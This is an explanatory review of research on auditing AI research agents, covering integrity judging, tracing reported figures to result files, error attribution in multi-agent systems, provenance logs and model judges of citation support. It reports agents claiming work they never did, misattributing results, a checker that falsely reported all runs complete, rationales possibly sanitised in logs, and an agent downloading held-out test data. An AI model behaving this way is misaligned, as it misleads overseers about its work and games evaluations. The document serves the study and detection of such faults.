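Some agents run experiments and write papers about them. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 submissions. Each submission had to include a paper, the code and the logs. A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, then answered questions about each submission's integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper trace to an entry in the logs.

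Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed every integrity question. Among the 114 that failed, the judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90, numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and false claims of completed work in 68. Many submissions had more than one of these faults.

Fixed rules could find some of these faults. Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analysed the judge's verdicts and report that one paper claimed 400 training epochs (passes through the data) where the logs recorded 320, and another claimed ten random seeds where the agent had run nine. A program can count epochs and seeds once someone has specified which logs belong to which claim. Finding other faults requires reading the code and the paper together. For example, one paper described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied.

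An experiment can also run successfully without being the one the agent planned. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) gives the example of an agent that plans to add a component to an existing model but, while coding, replaces part of the model instead. The resulting score is genuine, but it supports a different comparison from the one planned.

A program that checks whether all runs finished needs a reliable list of the planned runs. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included those families at only one setting. The agent then wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the same script. The checker reported "41/41" runs complete, although four planned runs had never started, and the agent kept relying on the checker in later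 reviews. Comparing the logs with the original plan would have revealed the missing runs.

This comparison is possible only if the agent saves its plan. Lee and colleagues asked for records such as a timestamped plan and a training log for each seed, but 128 of the 135 submissions had missing or inadequate files.

The number of passes, 21, also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same questions, it passed 12, while the official judge passed 6. Each judge was highly consistent when it regraded the same submission, so random variation explains little of the gap. Nobody has established which judge is closer to a human expert.

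### Which run produced a figure

A number that contradicts the evidence could be invented or could be a real result in the wrong place. To find out which is more common, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand, searching each agent's files for the result the paper described.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A file gives this value for the quantity described | 158 |
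| Wrong source | The value belongs to a different experiment, metric or run | 47 |
| Not found | No file supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting or an extraction error | 45 |

Of the 53 unsupported figures, 47 were in the agent's files but were misattributed. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that 81% of unsupported figures are misattributed in this way. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the value came from a run of the baseline. In another, a reported multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording how many seconds a step had taken. The other six figures had no source in the files, but they aren't necessarily inventions, because an agent may calculate a value while writing and never save it.

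Searching an agent's files for a reported value is a very weak test. In the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled, 87% and 95% of the unsupported figures passed. The files can contain thousands of numbers, so an incorrect value will often match one of them. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported figures to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

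### Using context and decoys

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that also tests whether the matching entry describes the right result. It uses fixed rules throughout and no model:

1. Extract each number from the paper with its context, which is the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. Extract every number from the agent's result files, with the names or text that describe it. Leave out the paper itself, the code and the agent's notes, since an agent's own prose is not evidence that an experiment produced a number.
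3. Find the entries that match the reported value after rounding, and ignore those in large dumps of raw data.
4. Score each match by how many words its description shares with the number's context in the paper.
5. Repeat the search with ten nearby decoy values, and certify the number only if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's.

If *C* is the set of words in the paper's context and *E* the set of words that describe the entry, the score is

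score = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

Suppose the context has nine different words, the entry's description has ten, and they share three. Together they contain 16 different words, so the score is 3 / (4 × 3), or 0.25. A long, generic description increases the denominator, so it can't score well just by containing a few common words.

One paper reported that an entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The best match in the record was an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits", whose value of 0.87487 scored 0.38. The decoys differed from the reported value by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in the last decimal place, in either direction, and ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759. None scored as high, and the checker certified the figure. The best match for the reported value of 0.1000 was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, just below the threshold.

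Decoys help prevent the checker from certifying a wrong number that matches a result by coincidence. If a file contains hundreds of similar results with similar names, a wrong number may well match one of them and score highly. The neighbouring numbers used as decoys will then probably score highly too, and the checker won't certify the wrong number. With the context score alone, the checker would certify 18.9% of the deliberately altered values, compared with 1.3% when decoys are added. Decoys make no difference to precision on the hand-labelled figures, which is about 92% either way, because most of the errors there are real results in the wrong place. They also cause the checker to miss more correct figures, so they would be useful mainly against an agent that invents numbers.

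The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled claims, and 78 of those were traceable. The researchers set the rules before labelling anything, and on submissions they had held back for a final test, 27 of 29 certified figures were right. The labels are reasonably good, though both annotators belonged to the research team. The annotators agreed closely (kappa 0.89), but when the main annotator relabelled 20 earlier figures, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source". The true precision may therefore be slightly lower than measured.

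A pass from this checker is strong evidence that a number came from the result the paper describes, but the checker certifies only about 23% of claims. Of the 126 labelled claims that it did not certify, 80 were traceable, so "not verified" can't be read as "false". Treating every uncertified claim as an error would be right for only 46 of the 126, a precision of 37%. Often the checker had found the correct entry, but the sentence reported several numbers and the extra words lowered the score. In other cases, a log line with a vague description scored higher than the correct entry.

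The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the evidence that the human annotators saw first: the labelling guide, the context in the paper and the three best-matching entries. They compared the methods on 129 claims not used for tuning, 94 of them traceable and 35 not.

| Method | Traceable figures accepted (of 94) | Unsupported figures accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 94 | 33 |
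| Rule-based checker | 51 | 6 |
| Model verifier | 91 | 11 |
| Checker and model agree | 51 | 1 |

The checker and the model both have 89% precision, but the model accepts nearly all the supported figures and almost twice as many unsupported ones as the checker. The gap is wider across all 211 claims, where the model accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported figures and the checker accepted 7. All 19 were real values from the wrong source, the most common error in these papers. The two methods work well together, since only one of the 52 figures that both accepted was wrong. They are not fully independent, however, because the model chose among entries that the checker's search had found.

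The checker certified 76% of figures for GPT-6 Astra, though from only four submissions, and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven agents. It certified 14% for Claude Opus 5.5, yet the official judge rated that agent's integrity almost as highly as Sol's. The judging includes only two or three questions about numbers per submission, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge confirmed the headline results and did not check the rest. They have not yet tested this on a labelled sample of Opus 5.5's figures.

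All of these findings come from one benchmark, where papers are in LaTeX (a format that keeps tables readable by software) and results are in plain data files. An agent that stores its results in a database would need a different checker. Developers could prevent many misattributions by having software insert each value from a named result file instead of letting the model retype it.

### Which agent introduced an error

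Many research systems are teams of agents. Typically a searcher summarises web pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report. An error can enter at any stage, and the later agents may then repeat it faithfully. Hirsch and colleagues find its origin by comparing each agent's output with that agent's own inputs, which they take from the log. They sort the errors into four types:

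- **Hallucination:** the agent's inputs don't support the sentence.
- **Uncited input reliance:** the inputs support the sentence, but only through material that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the agent had cited material but gave no citation.
- **Insufficient citations:** the agent gave some citations but left out ones that the sentence needs.

To classify a sentence, a model first extracts every passage in the inputs that supports it and judges whether the passages together are enough. If they aren't, the sentence is a hallucination. Otherwise, the model identifies each passage's citations, the method drops the passages that have none, and the model judges support again. The model then identifies the sentence's own citations. If the sentence has any, the method keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence, and the model judges support a final time.

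Fixed rules are only a small part of this method. They confirm that the extracted passages occur word for word in the inputs, compare the sets of citations, and remove any address that the log doesn't contain. A model makes every decision about support. It also decides which citation belongs to which sentence, because writers often place one citation after several sentences. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, the method chose the same category 76% of the time (a kappa of 0.62), which is not far below the kappa of 0.71 between two people labelling independently.

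If an agent passes the test, the method moves back to the agent that supplied the supporting passage and repeats it. This gives the following results for AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia:

| Agent | Its own sentences with an error | Share of final-report errors it introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher (summaries) | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |

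The orchestrator introduced most of the errors in the final reports, even though it made fewer errors per sentence than the researcher. This is because the orchestrator writes the report itself, while much of what the researcher writes never reaches it. A developer who looked only at error rates would probably try to fix the researcher instead of the orchestrator.

Snippets copied from a single document were far more reliable. Only 3.8% of AI-Q's snippets had an error, meaning that they lost context they needed when they were cut from the page. In another system, MS-Agent, even summaries had an error rate of only 0.9% when each covered one document. AI-Q's searcher summarises all the results of a search together, which may explain why its summaries had a much higher error rate, though the systems also use different models.

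Hirsch and colleagues then replaced the researcher's notes in AI-Q with snippets from the pages the notes cited. The share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had a similar effect on support. Neither change noticeably affected report quality. The test covered only 50 questions, and the standard errors on the support figures are about four points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

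### Whether logs are enough

Rasheed and colleagues argue that an ordinary log is the wrong kind of record for checking claims. It lists the queries, papers and code that an agent used, but not which passage supports which sentence, or why the agent chose one finding over another that contradicted it. Running the agent again doesn't help, because the model may make different choices the second time.

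One proposal is for agents to store links between each claim and the evidence for and against it. An auditor could then measure what share of claims have such links, how many of the links are valid, whether the report discloses conflicting evidence, and how much work the checking takes. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) also proposes storing each claim with its evidence, and describes a log of prompts and tool calls as necessary but not sufficient.

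Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker is a partial counterexample. It uses ordinary files to link numbers to the runs they came from, without the agent's cooperation, but it succeeds for only about a quarter of the numbers. Numbers are also the easiest kind of claim to trace, whereas a conclusion drawn from several experiments may not correspond to any single entry in the record.

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how much the form of the record matters. Their system saves a checkpoint after every step, containing the question, a written report of the result and a copy of the code. They took 50 claims each from this system, from Kosmos, which leaves notebooks and transcripts, and from a general coding agent, which leaves one large working folder. In each set, they altered 25 claims to exaggerate the results, then asked a model to find the altered ones using that system's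 record.

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, the F1 score was 0.965 for DiscoveryAgent's record and lower for the other two. Without a record, it fell to between 0.135 and 0.315. An auditor that flagged all 50 claims would score 0.67, so the auditors without a record probably flagged very few. A false claim such as "the model reached 87% accuracy" looks no more suspicious than the same claim with the true figure of, say, 84%.

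The other records usually contained the evidence too, but it was harder to find. One altered claim about Kosmos's work gave a dataset's coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary gave no figure and pointed to another file. In the coding agent's case, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence for that warning was scattered across separate experiments.

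This supports the view that a raw log isn't enough in practice. It is weaker evidence for the value of linking claims to evidence, because DiscoveryAgent's record differs from the others in several ways. DiscoveryAgent's developers also designed the test. The three sets contained different claims, so some may have been easier to check, although the result held when the researchers allowed for the type and difficulty of the alterations.

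Human reviewers also found more errors when they had the record. Queen and colleagues inserted errors into a paper and gave eight reviewers an hour to find them. Four reviewers had the paper and the code, and found an average of 0.25 inserted errors each. The other four also had the checkpoints and a model to question about them, and found an average of 3.5. The groups were small, and the record and the model were introduced together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

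A record can also reveal actions that a report leaves out. While questioning the audit model about an earlier run, the researchers found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded the test data it was supposed to predict. The checkpoints showed when this had happened, so the researchers returned to the previous round, blocked the download and reran the later work.

### Observed and declared links

An agent that misreports a source in its report could also misreport it in the links it writes between claims and evidence. *K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that keeps two records to deal with this. The agent writes a notebook of its hypotheses, methods and conclusions. The surrounding application records the agent's actions in a separate log, which the agent has no tool for writing to.

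For each action, the log lists the tool, its inputs, the time, and the files that the action read or changed. It also stores a fingerprint of each file, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if even one character does. Every link between an action and a file then gets one of three labels:

- **Observed:** the tool named the file, or the application compared the folder before and after a command and saw the change.
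- **Inferred:** the file changed, but a neighbouring action could have been responsible.
- **Declared:** the model stated that the action used the file, and nothing else confirms it. The application never upgrades a declared link.

Suppose an agent runs a script that draws a chart, then writes in its notebook that the chart uses the corrected data. The application can observe that the script produced the chart. If the agent's statement is the only evidence of which data the script used, the connection between the chart and the data stays declared. If the agent later redraws the chart, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the application marks the notebook's citation as out of date, whereas an ordinary link would lead to the new chart without warning.

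An observed link proves that an action touched a file, but it doesn't prove that the file supports the conclusion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for agents in general in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of such records. Software can log which document an agent retrieved, but either a later assessor or the agent itself must judge whether the document supports a claim. They class a citation that an agent generates as declared, the weakest kind of link. By this standard, the citations in a research agent's report still need checking, even when the log confirms that the agent opened every page.

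K-Dense's log also has gaps. It does not yet record which software packages an analysis used, and when the agent hands work to a helper, the application reconstructs the helper's actions afterwards. Brueckner and colleagues compared their assistant with two commercial platforms, but they scored the finished files and did not test whether the log helps anyone find errors.

Wang and colleagues also found that the systems they reviewed rarely report any protection against someone altering the log later. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, adds that an agent may log a cleaned-up reason for a decision it made on other grounds. Steps outside the monitored environment leave no entry. If a researcher corrects a table by hand, for example, the corrected figure will have no source in the record, and a checker will treat it as invented.

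## Judging whether the source supports the claim

A citation can pass every check described so far and still mislead, because the source may not support the claim. Checking this requires comparing the meaning of the claim and the source, and a report may contain hundreds of citations, so developers often use a language model to do it.

### The steps of a support check

A checker splits the report into claims, finds the relevant passage in each source, decides whether the passage supports the claim, and applies a threshold that turns the decision into a pass or a flag. Its designers' choices at each step change how many citations fail.

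Suppose a report states, "Melatonin helps nurses on night shifts fall asleep faster and has no side effects," and the cited article supports only the first half. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro et al., 2026) labels whole sentences and fails a sentence if any part of it is unsupported, so this one would fail. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang et al., 2026), a system that answers legal questions, first splits the text into smaller claims. One claim would then pass and the other fail, which shows the reader which half is unsupported. But the model that splits the text can drop a claim, and no later step checks the dropped claim. Qian and colleagues note that their accuracy figures can't reveal such losses, because their annotators labelled only the claims that the system had extracted.

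The next choice is how much of the source the checker should read. A checker that reads only the abstract will flag a correct claim whose evidence is in the results section. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting off each passage at a fixed length makes the share of unsupported citations look several times larger. Their checker moves a 600-character window along the passage, 300 characters at a time, and accepts the claim if any window supports it. A claim that depends on two distant sentences, like George Harrison's age, could still fail. A longer passage also has more windows, which gives the checker more chances to accept a claim by mistake.

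A fixed rule can often find the relevant passage in a source. Goo and colleagues tested BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. For 1,375 questions about scientific papers, the top-ranked passage was the one people had marked as evidence 69% of the time. The rate was 89% for the half of the answers that shared the most words with their evidence, and 30% for the quarter that shared the fewest. But BM25 can't determine what the passage establishes. In another dataset, passages that contradicted a claim shared nearly as many words with it as passages that supported it.

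Someone also has to decide how to count partial support. Suppose six of a report's ten citations fully support their claims, three partly support them and one does not support its claim at all. Liu and colleagues count partial support as an error, so the report would score 60%. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI-written legal research reports in Chinese, gives partial support half a mark, so the score would be 75%. A checker that accepted any support would give 90%. *LegalCiteTrust* also gives full marks to a description that leaves out something minor and half marks to one that leaves out something important, so the judge has to decide which omissions matter.

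Some judges output yes or no, while others output a score from 0 to 1. With a score, the designers must choose a cut-off below which a citation fails. Even a cut-off of 0.5 may produce far more misses than false alarms, or the reverse.

### Judging a claim against a short passage

Model judges do best when someone has already found the evidence. Liu and colleagues gave eight models each claim in VeriCite with its passage, and asked them to label the citation correct or choose one of the nine error types. They then merged the nine types into a single "incorrect" label, and report that the models judged between 94.9% and 97.8% of the citations correctly when they reasoned before answering.

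These figures are probably too high. Merging the error types doesn't change which citations a model labelled correct, so the F1 for that label must be the same in both analyses. In the paper, it is between 0.78 and 0.86. With 504 correct citations among 1,453, an F1 in that range means the models got only about 80% to 92% of the two-way decisions right. That is still well above the 65% a checker would score by rejecting every citation.

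Naming the error was much harder. The models scored between 47% and 60% on macro-F1, which averages F1 across the ten labels so that rare labels count as much as common ones. Reasoning before answering raised macro-F1 by 13 points on average, with the largest gains on claims that were too broad or too narrow, but it made little difference to the two-way decisions.

The models also did poorly on some errors that a proofreader would consider simple. None had an F1 above 0.55 for swapped entities. According to Liu and colleagues, the models' written reasoning shows that they tend to correct a wrong word before comparing the claim with the passage. In one case, a claim had "device learning" where the source had "machine learning". Qwen-3.6-Plus labelled the difference "a minor typo" and passed the citation. A checker that did the same with the name of a drug could hide a serious error. A word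 search would flag the change, so it is useful alongside a model judge.

Qian and colleagues found a similar gap between detecting a problem and naming it. Their judge labels each claim as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited, and two people with legal training labelled 148 of the same claims. On the claims where the two people agreed, the judge's flags had a precision of 80% and a recall of 88%. But its kappa with them on the exact label was only 0.28, compared with 0.85 between the two people. The judge is therefore useful for flagging problems, though its exact label only hints at what the problem is. The sample had equal numbers of the judge's four labels, so the judge's recall in ordinary use could be quite different.

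### Rejecting good citations

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* gave its judges the cited web page instead of a short passage. The test uses 624 claim-citation pairs from one long report on 25 topics, from black holes to sourdough. The researchers altered about 60% of the pairs, for example by changing a date, reversing cause and effect, or linking to a page on another subject. Six models labelled every pair, and a human reviewer checked the labels and settled disagreements.

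By these labels, the sources support 18.4% of the claims. The researchers left about 40% of the claims unaltered, so probably more than half of those also lacked support.

The eight judges' agreement with the final labels ranged from a kappa of 0.58 to 0.70, and the differences in their F1 scores on support could easily be due to chance. Two of the eight had helped to produce the labels, which may have raised their scores slightly. The judges rejected most of the altered claims, from about 86% for the subtlest kinds of change to nearly 100% for the most obvious. But they also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims.

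Two judges with almost the same kappa can make opposite mistakes. The counts below are calculated from the paper's rates.

| Judge | Kappa | Supported citations rejected (of 115) | Unsupported citations accepted (of 509) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.58 | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.59 | 54 | 12 |

About nine in ten of each judge's flags were correct, but that share falls when errors are rare, as it does with fake references. Suppose 80 of 1,000 citations are unsupported, which is close to the rate of major errors in medical journals. If the judges' error rates stayed the same, GPT-5.4-mini would flag about 69 of the unsupported citations and 168 supported ones, so 29% of its flags would be correct. GPT-OSS-120B would flag about 78 unsupported citations and 432 supported ones, so 15% of its flags would be correct.

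### Judging a whole report

A judge's task is harder still if it must find one fault in a long document. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one fault into each of a set of research agents' reports and execution records, leaving everything else unchanged. Two people with graduate-level training then confirmed that each fault was there. A judge scored the original and altered versions separately, and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

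Of the 14 judges, the best succeeded on 45.7% of the pairs with a fault in the agent's reasoning, 54.5% of those with a fault in its use of tools, and 47.5% of those with a fault in the final report. A tie counts as a failure, so a judge that gives both versions four out of five fails without having preferred the faulty one. Rates near 50% therefore don't necessarily mean that a judge did no better than tossing a coin. The results show that an overall score is a poor way to detect a single fault, but they don't measure how often a judge would be wrong about whether one passage supports one claim.

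When the judges scored reports in small chunks rather than whole, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. This supports checking one claim-citation pair at a time. However, some faults, such as drifting from the user's question, were easier to detect in the whole document.

### Agreement with a legal expert

Li and colleagues report the highest kappa, an average of 0.82 between their judge and a legal expert over 837 judgements. The judge assessed citations that AI systems had produced in legal reports. It received the claim, its context in the report and the text of the law or case, and decided whether the report described the source faithfully and whether the source supported the claim.

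This average includes 364 judgements about whether the law or case exists. Checking whether a law exists means parsing the citation and looking it up in a database, without a model. But the kappas for the judgements about meaning are just as high, at 0.80 to 0.92. Two experts who labelled the same citations of laws had kappas of 0.73 on faithful description and 0.83 on support, so the judge agreed with the first expert about as well as the second expert did.

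The judge had an advantage over the second expert, though. The researchers had developed its instructions with the first expert, whose labels then became the standard, while the second expert was less involved in the project. The researchers used a separate set of examples to develop the instructions, so the judge had not been tuned on the test itself. But the kappa still measures how closely the judge follows one expert's approach, and another expert might well have judged the borderline cases differently.

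Li and colleagues also had a model revise reports using the results of the checks. They scored each citation from 0 to 1 by multiplying its scores for existence, faithful description and support. The average rose from 0.74 before revision to 0.81 when the model was told only which sources did not exist, and to 0.89 when it also received the judgements about meaning. The feedback and the final scores came from the same evaluation method, so some of the second gain may come from revisions that fit that method's biases.

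### Why the results differ

The four tests give very different impressions of model judges, mostly because they set different tasks.

| Test | What the judge receives | Where the faults come from | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A claim and a short passage | People distorted correct citations | 94.9–97.8% of two-way decisions right, but probably nearer 80–92% |
| Li and colleagues | A claim, its context and the source text | AI systems made them while writing reports | Kappa of 0.82 |
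| *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* | A claim and the cited web page | Researchers altered most of the claims | Kappas of 0.58–0.70 |
| *Time to REFLECT* | A whole report or execution record | A model inserted one fault | At most 54.5% of pairs ranked correctly |

A judge that is given the passage doesn't have to find it, which is a large part of the task. Huang and colleagues' *DeepFact* compares several systems that check claims in research reports against the wider literature. Those that relied on search snippets got at most 58.5% of the claims right, while one that queried each document in detail got 83.4% with the same underlying model. But *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, found that judging support remained difficult even when the cited authority was supplied.

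Test results also depend on where the errors come from. Nearly half of the errors in VeriCite are of the type that was easiest for models to detect, where the passage contains no evidence for the claim. A swapped date or a reversed cause is also easier to define, and perhaps to detect, than a sentence that goes slightly further than its source. Errors that agents make while writing are the best test, but collecting them takes a lot of work because someone has to find them first.

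Giving a judge additional information can make it less accurate. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a cited document was still in force. With a correct publisher's record of which documents had replaced which, they did almost as well as a direct lookup. When the researchers deleted some entries from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer of the affected citations than they did from the documents' text alone, and they usually did not mention the missing entries. Labelling the record as incomplete brought three of the four judges most of the way back to their text-only performance, including their false alarms.

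When a system passes the results of fixed rules to a model acting as judge, the model may treat "no retraction found" as evidence that an article is sound, and so overlook a warning on the page itself. The system should therefore also tell the model how complete the retraction database is.

### Different judges on the same citations

Goo and colleagues had five judges assess the same citations, which came from answers to scientific questions by four models, with and without two published research systems. The share of citations called unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%, depending on the judge.

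Most of this range comes from how strict the judges are. On claims that people had labelled, the most lenient judge, a small model called AttrScore, accepted 90% of supported claims and flagged 54% of unsupported ones. The strictest, a version of DeBERTa trained to decide whether one text follows from another, accepted only 25% of supported claims and flagged 97% of unsupported ones. A judge this strict will therefore have rejected many good citations in arriving at a rate of 18%.

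AttrScore, DeBERTa and a third judge, GPT-4o, were about equally good at ranking claims. Given a random supported claim and a random unsupported one, each judge scores the supported claim higher between 87% and 90% of the time. The judges differ mainly in how high a claim must score to count as supported. An unsupported-citation rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the judge and its threshold, and we can't compare rates from studies that used different judges.

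Strictness doesn't explain all of the disagreement, however. The three judges also assessed the same 300 citations from the research systems. These counts are calculated from their rates of agreement:

| Judges | Flagged by the first | Flagged by the second | Flagged by both | Agreement on flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and DeBERTa | 13 | 53 | 9 | 0.27 |
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 | 20 | 5 | 0.30 |
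| DeBERTa and GPT-4o | 53 | 20 | 11 | 0.30 |

Agreement on flags is twice the number of shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both judges. AttrScore and DeBERTa could not have scored above 0.39, because DeBERTa flagged so many more citations than AttrScore. But AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations and had only five in common. The counts are small, so the figures are uncertain. Still, two reviewers who relied on different judges would spend most of their time on different citations.

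### Setting a threshold from known errors

Goo and colleagues propose a way to use an unreliable judge without trusting its verdicts. It relies on a general statistical method called conformal prediction, which here sets a threshold that catches a chosen share of unsupported citations:

1. Collect *n* citations that people have judged unsupported, and sort the judge's scores for them from lowest to highest. A low score means that support is unlikely.
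2. Choose *α*, the share of unsupported citations that you are willing to miss.
3. Calculate *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". The threshold is the *k*th smallest score.
4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the threshold.

With 99 known errors and a tolerance of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

This works because a new unsupported citation, if it is the same kind of error as the 99 known ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted together. The rule flags it if it takes one of the first 90 places, so it has a 90% chance of being flagged. Tied scores can only raise that chance, because the rule also flags scores equal to the threshold.

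The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the new citation, and it matters when there are few known errors. With 25 errors, *k* is 24, and the rule caught 92% of new errors in a simulation. Without the correction, taking the 90% point of the 25 scores caught only 85%. With fewer than nine errors, *k* is larger than *n*, so guaranteeing a 90% catch rate requires flagging everything.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the judge is. Even a judge that gave random scores would meet it, by flagging about 90% of all citations. The method limits only the share of errors missed, and the number of false alarms depends on how good the judge is. The guarantee is also an average over many sets of known errors, so the threshold from any one set may catch somewhat less than 90% of errors.

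The most important assumption is that new errors resemble the known ones. Goo and colleagues first set the threshold using easy errors, which paired a claim with an irrelevant passage from the right paper. AttrScore gave these an average score of 0.20. A threshold of 0.42 caught 90% of them and flagged only about 3% of the citations from one research system and 6% from the other.

They then applied the same threshold to 71 harder errors, where the passage was on the right topic but contradicted the claim. These errors scored 0.50 on average, and the threshold caught only 37% of them. Catching 90% required a threshold of 0.83, which flagged about 46% of the research systems' citations. If 80 of 1,000 citations were unsupported and all 80 were this hard to detect, reviewers would have to read 460 citations to find about 72 errors. The researchers expect real errors to fall between the easy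 and hard sets in difficulty.

One recommendation is to reset the judge's threshold for each new system by having people label at least 200 of the citations the judge flags. But if people label only flagged citations, the sample will leave out every unsupported citation that the judge passed, and the new threshold will be too low. A random sample of all citations would avoid this problem, but if 8% of citations are unsupported, people would have to label about 2,500 to find 200 unsupported ones.

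### How reliable the human labels are

All of these tests treat human labels as the correct answers. In the medical studies that reported agreement between raters, kappa averaged 0.73, so the labels are uncertain. Some cases have no clear answer. In one VeriCite example, the claim is that a study used a dataset containing "user questions". The cited passage describes training data for an "intent classifier", software that works out what a user wants, but doesn't mention questions. The annotators accepted the citation because such a classifier implies user questions, while five of the eight models classified it as an error.

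Experts can also be wrong when there is a clear answer. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects. The researchers mixed in some claims whose answers they already knew, most of them made by inserting an error into a real sentence. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly.

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained an inserted error. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, so the experts' low score does not mean they were little better than guessing. They must have accepted at least 33 of the false claims, because wrongly rejecting all 23 true ones would not account for all their mistakes.

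The researchers then had an AI agent check the same claims and give its evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. An expert compared the two arguments and decided whether to change the label. Over three rounds, each with a stronger agent, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

The experts used their own judgment rather than simply deferring to the agent. In the first of these rounds, the agent was right about 73% of the hidden claims and the experts were right about 80.4%, which was better than either had managed alone. The experts corrected their own mistake after a correct challenge on 22.4% of the claims, rejected a wrong challenge on 13.3%, and were misled by the agent on only 2.8%.

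This is good evidence that experts are more reliable when they settle disputes than when they label claims once, though the design can't separate the effect of better agents from the effect of seeing the same claims several times. The experts were also judging whether each claim was true according to the wider literature, which takes far more searching than checking whether one source supports it. Human labels for support may therefore be more than 60.8% accurate.

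Settling disputes also takes less time than labelling everything. The experts had to label 621 claims in the first round, but had to review only 361, 247 and 182 in the next three rounds, which together took about a third of their total time. The experts save time by skipping claims on which they and the agent agree, but some of those labels are wrong. In the first round of challenges, both were wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the experts corrected none of them.

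## What share of the failures the deterministic checks find

Judging whether a source supports a claim is slow and uncertain, so it matters how many faulty citations fixed rules can find without that judgment. The share depends on the mistakes an agent makes. A database search will find most of the failures if half the agent's references are invented, but almost none if the references are real and its claims go beyond what the sources support.

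### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues measured both problems in the same reports. They gave 14 models a web search tool and 130 research questions from two public test sets. A parser that uses no model split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the parser also applied it to the uncited sentences before it.

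Each pair went through three checks. Software requested the page and passed the link if it returned readable content. A model judge then decided whether the page was on the claim's topic. In a separate check, a model judge decided whether the page supported the claim's facts, numbers and dates.

For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the fact check. The table below applies the rates for six of the 14 models to a report with 200 citations.

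| Model | Links that fail | Pages off topic or unavailable | Citations that fail the fact check | Most that the link rule could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 46 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 32 | 92 | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 39 | 103 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 13 | 105 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 1 | 25 | 122 | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 38 | 79 | 131 | 29% |

The last column assumes that every citation with a dead link also fails the fact check. On that assumption, dead links account for 2.6 of Claude Opus 4.5's 46.4 failures before rounding, or about 6%. At least 37 of its 46 failed citations link to a working page on the right topic. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed, so in a typical 200-citation report the link rule would find none of its 105 failures.

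A citation with a working link is therefore only slightly more likely to pass the fact check. For Claude Opus 4.5, the chance of passing rises from 76.8% to about 78% (76.8 / 98.7) when the 1.3% of links that fail are excluded.

The link rule is more useful for weaker or older systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested web addresses in 2025 and found that 18.5% of the links from Google's deep research agent were dead, which would be 37 in a 200-citation report. Newer models have also replaced the frontier models in the table, so the table's rates may not hold for current agents.

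### More searching, less support

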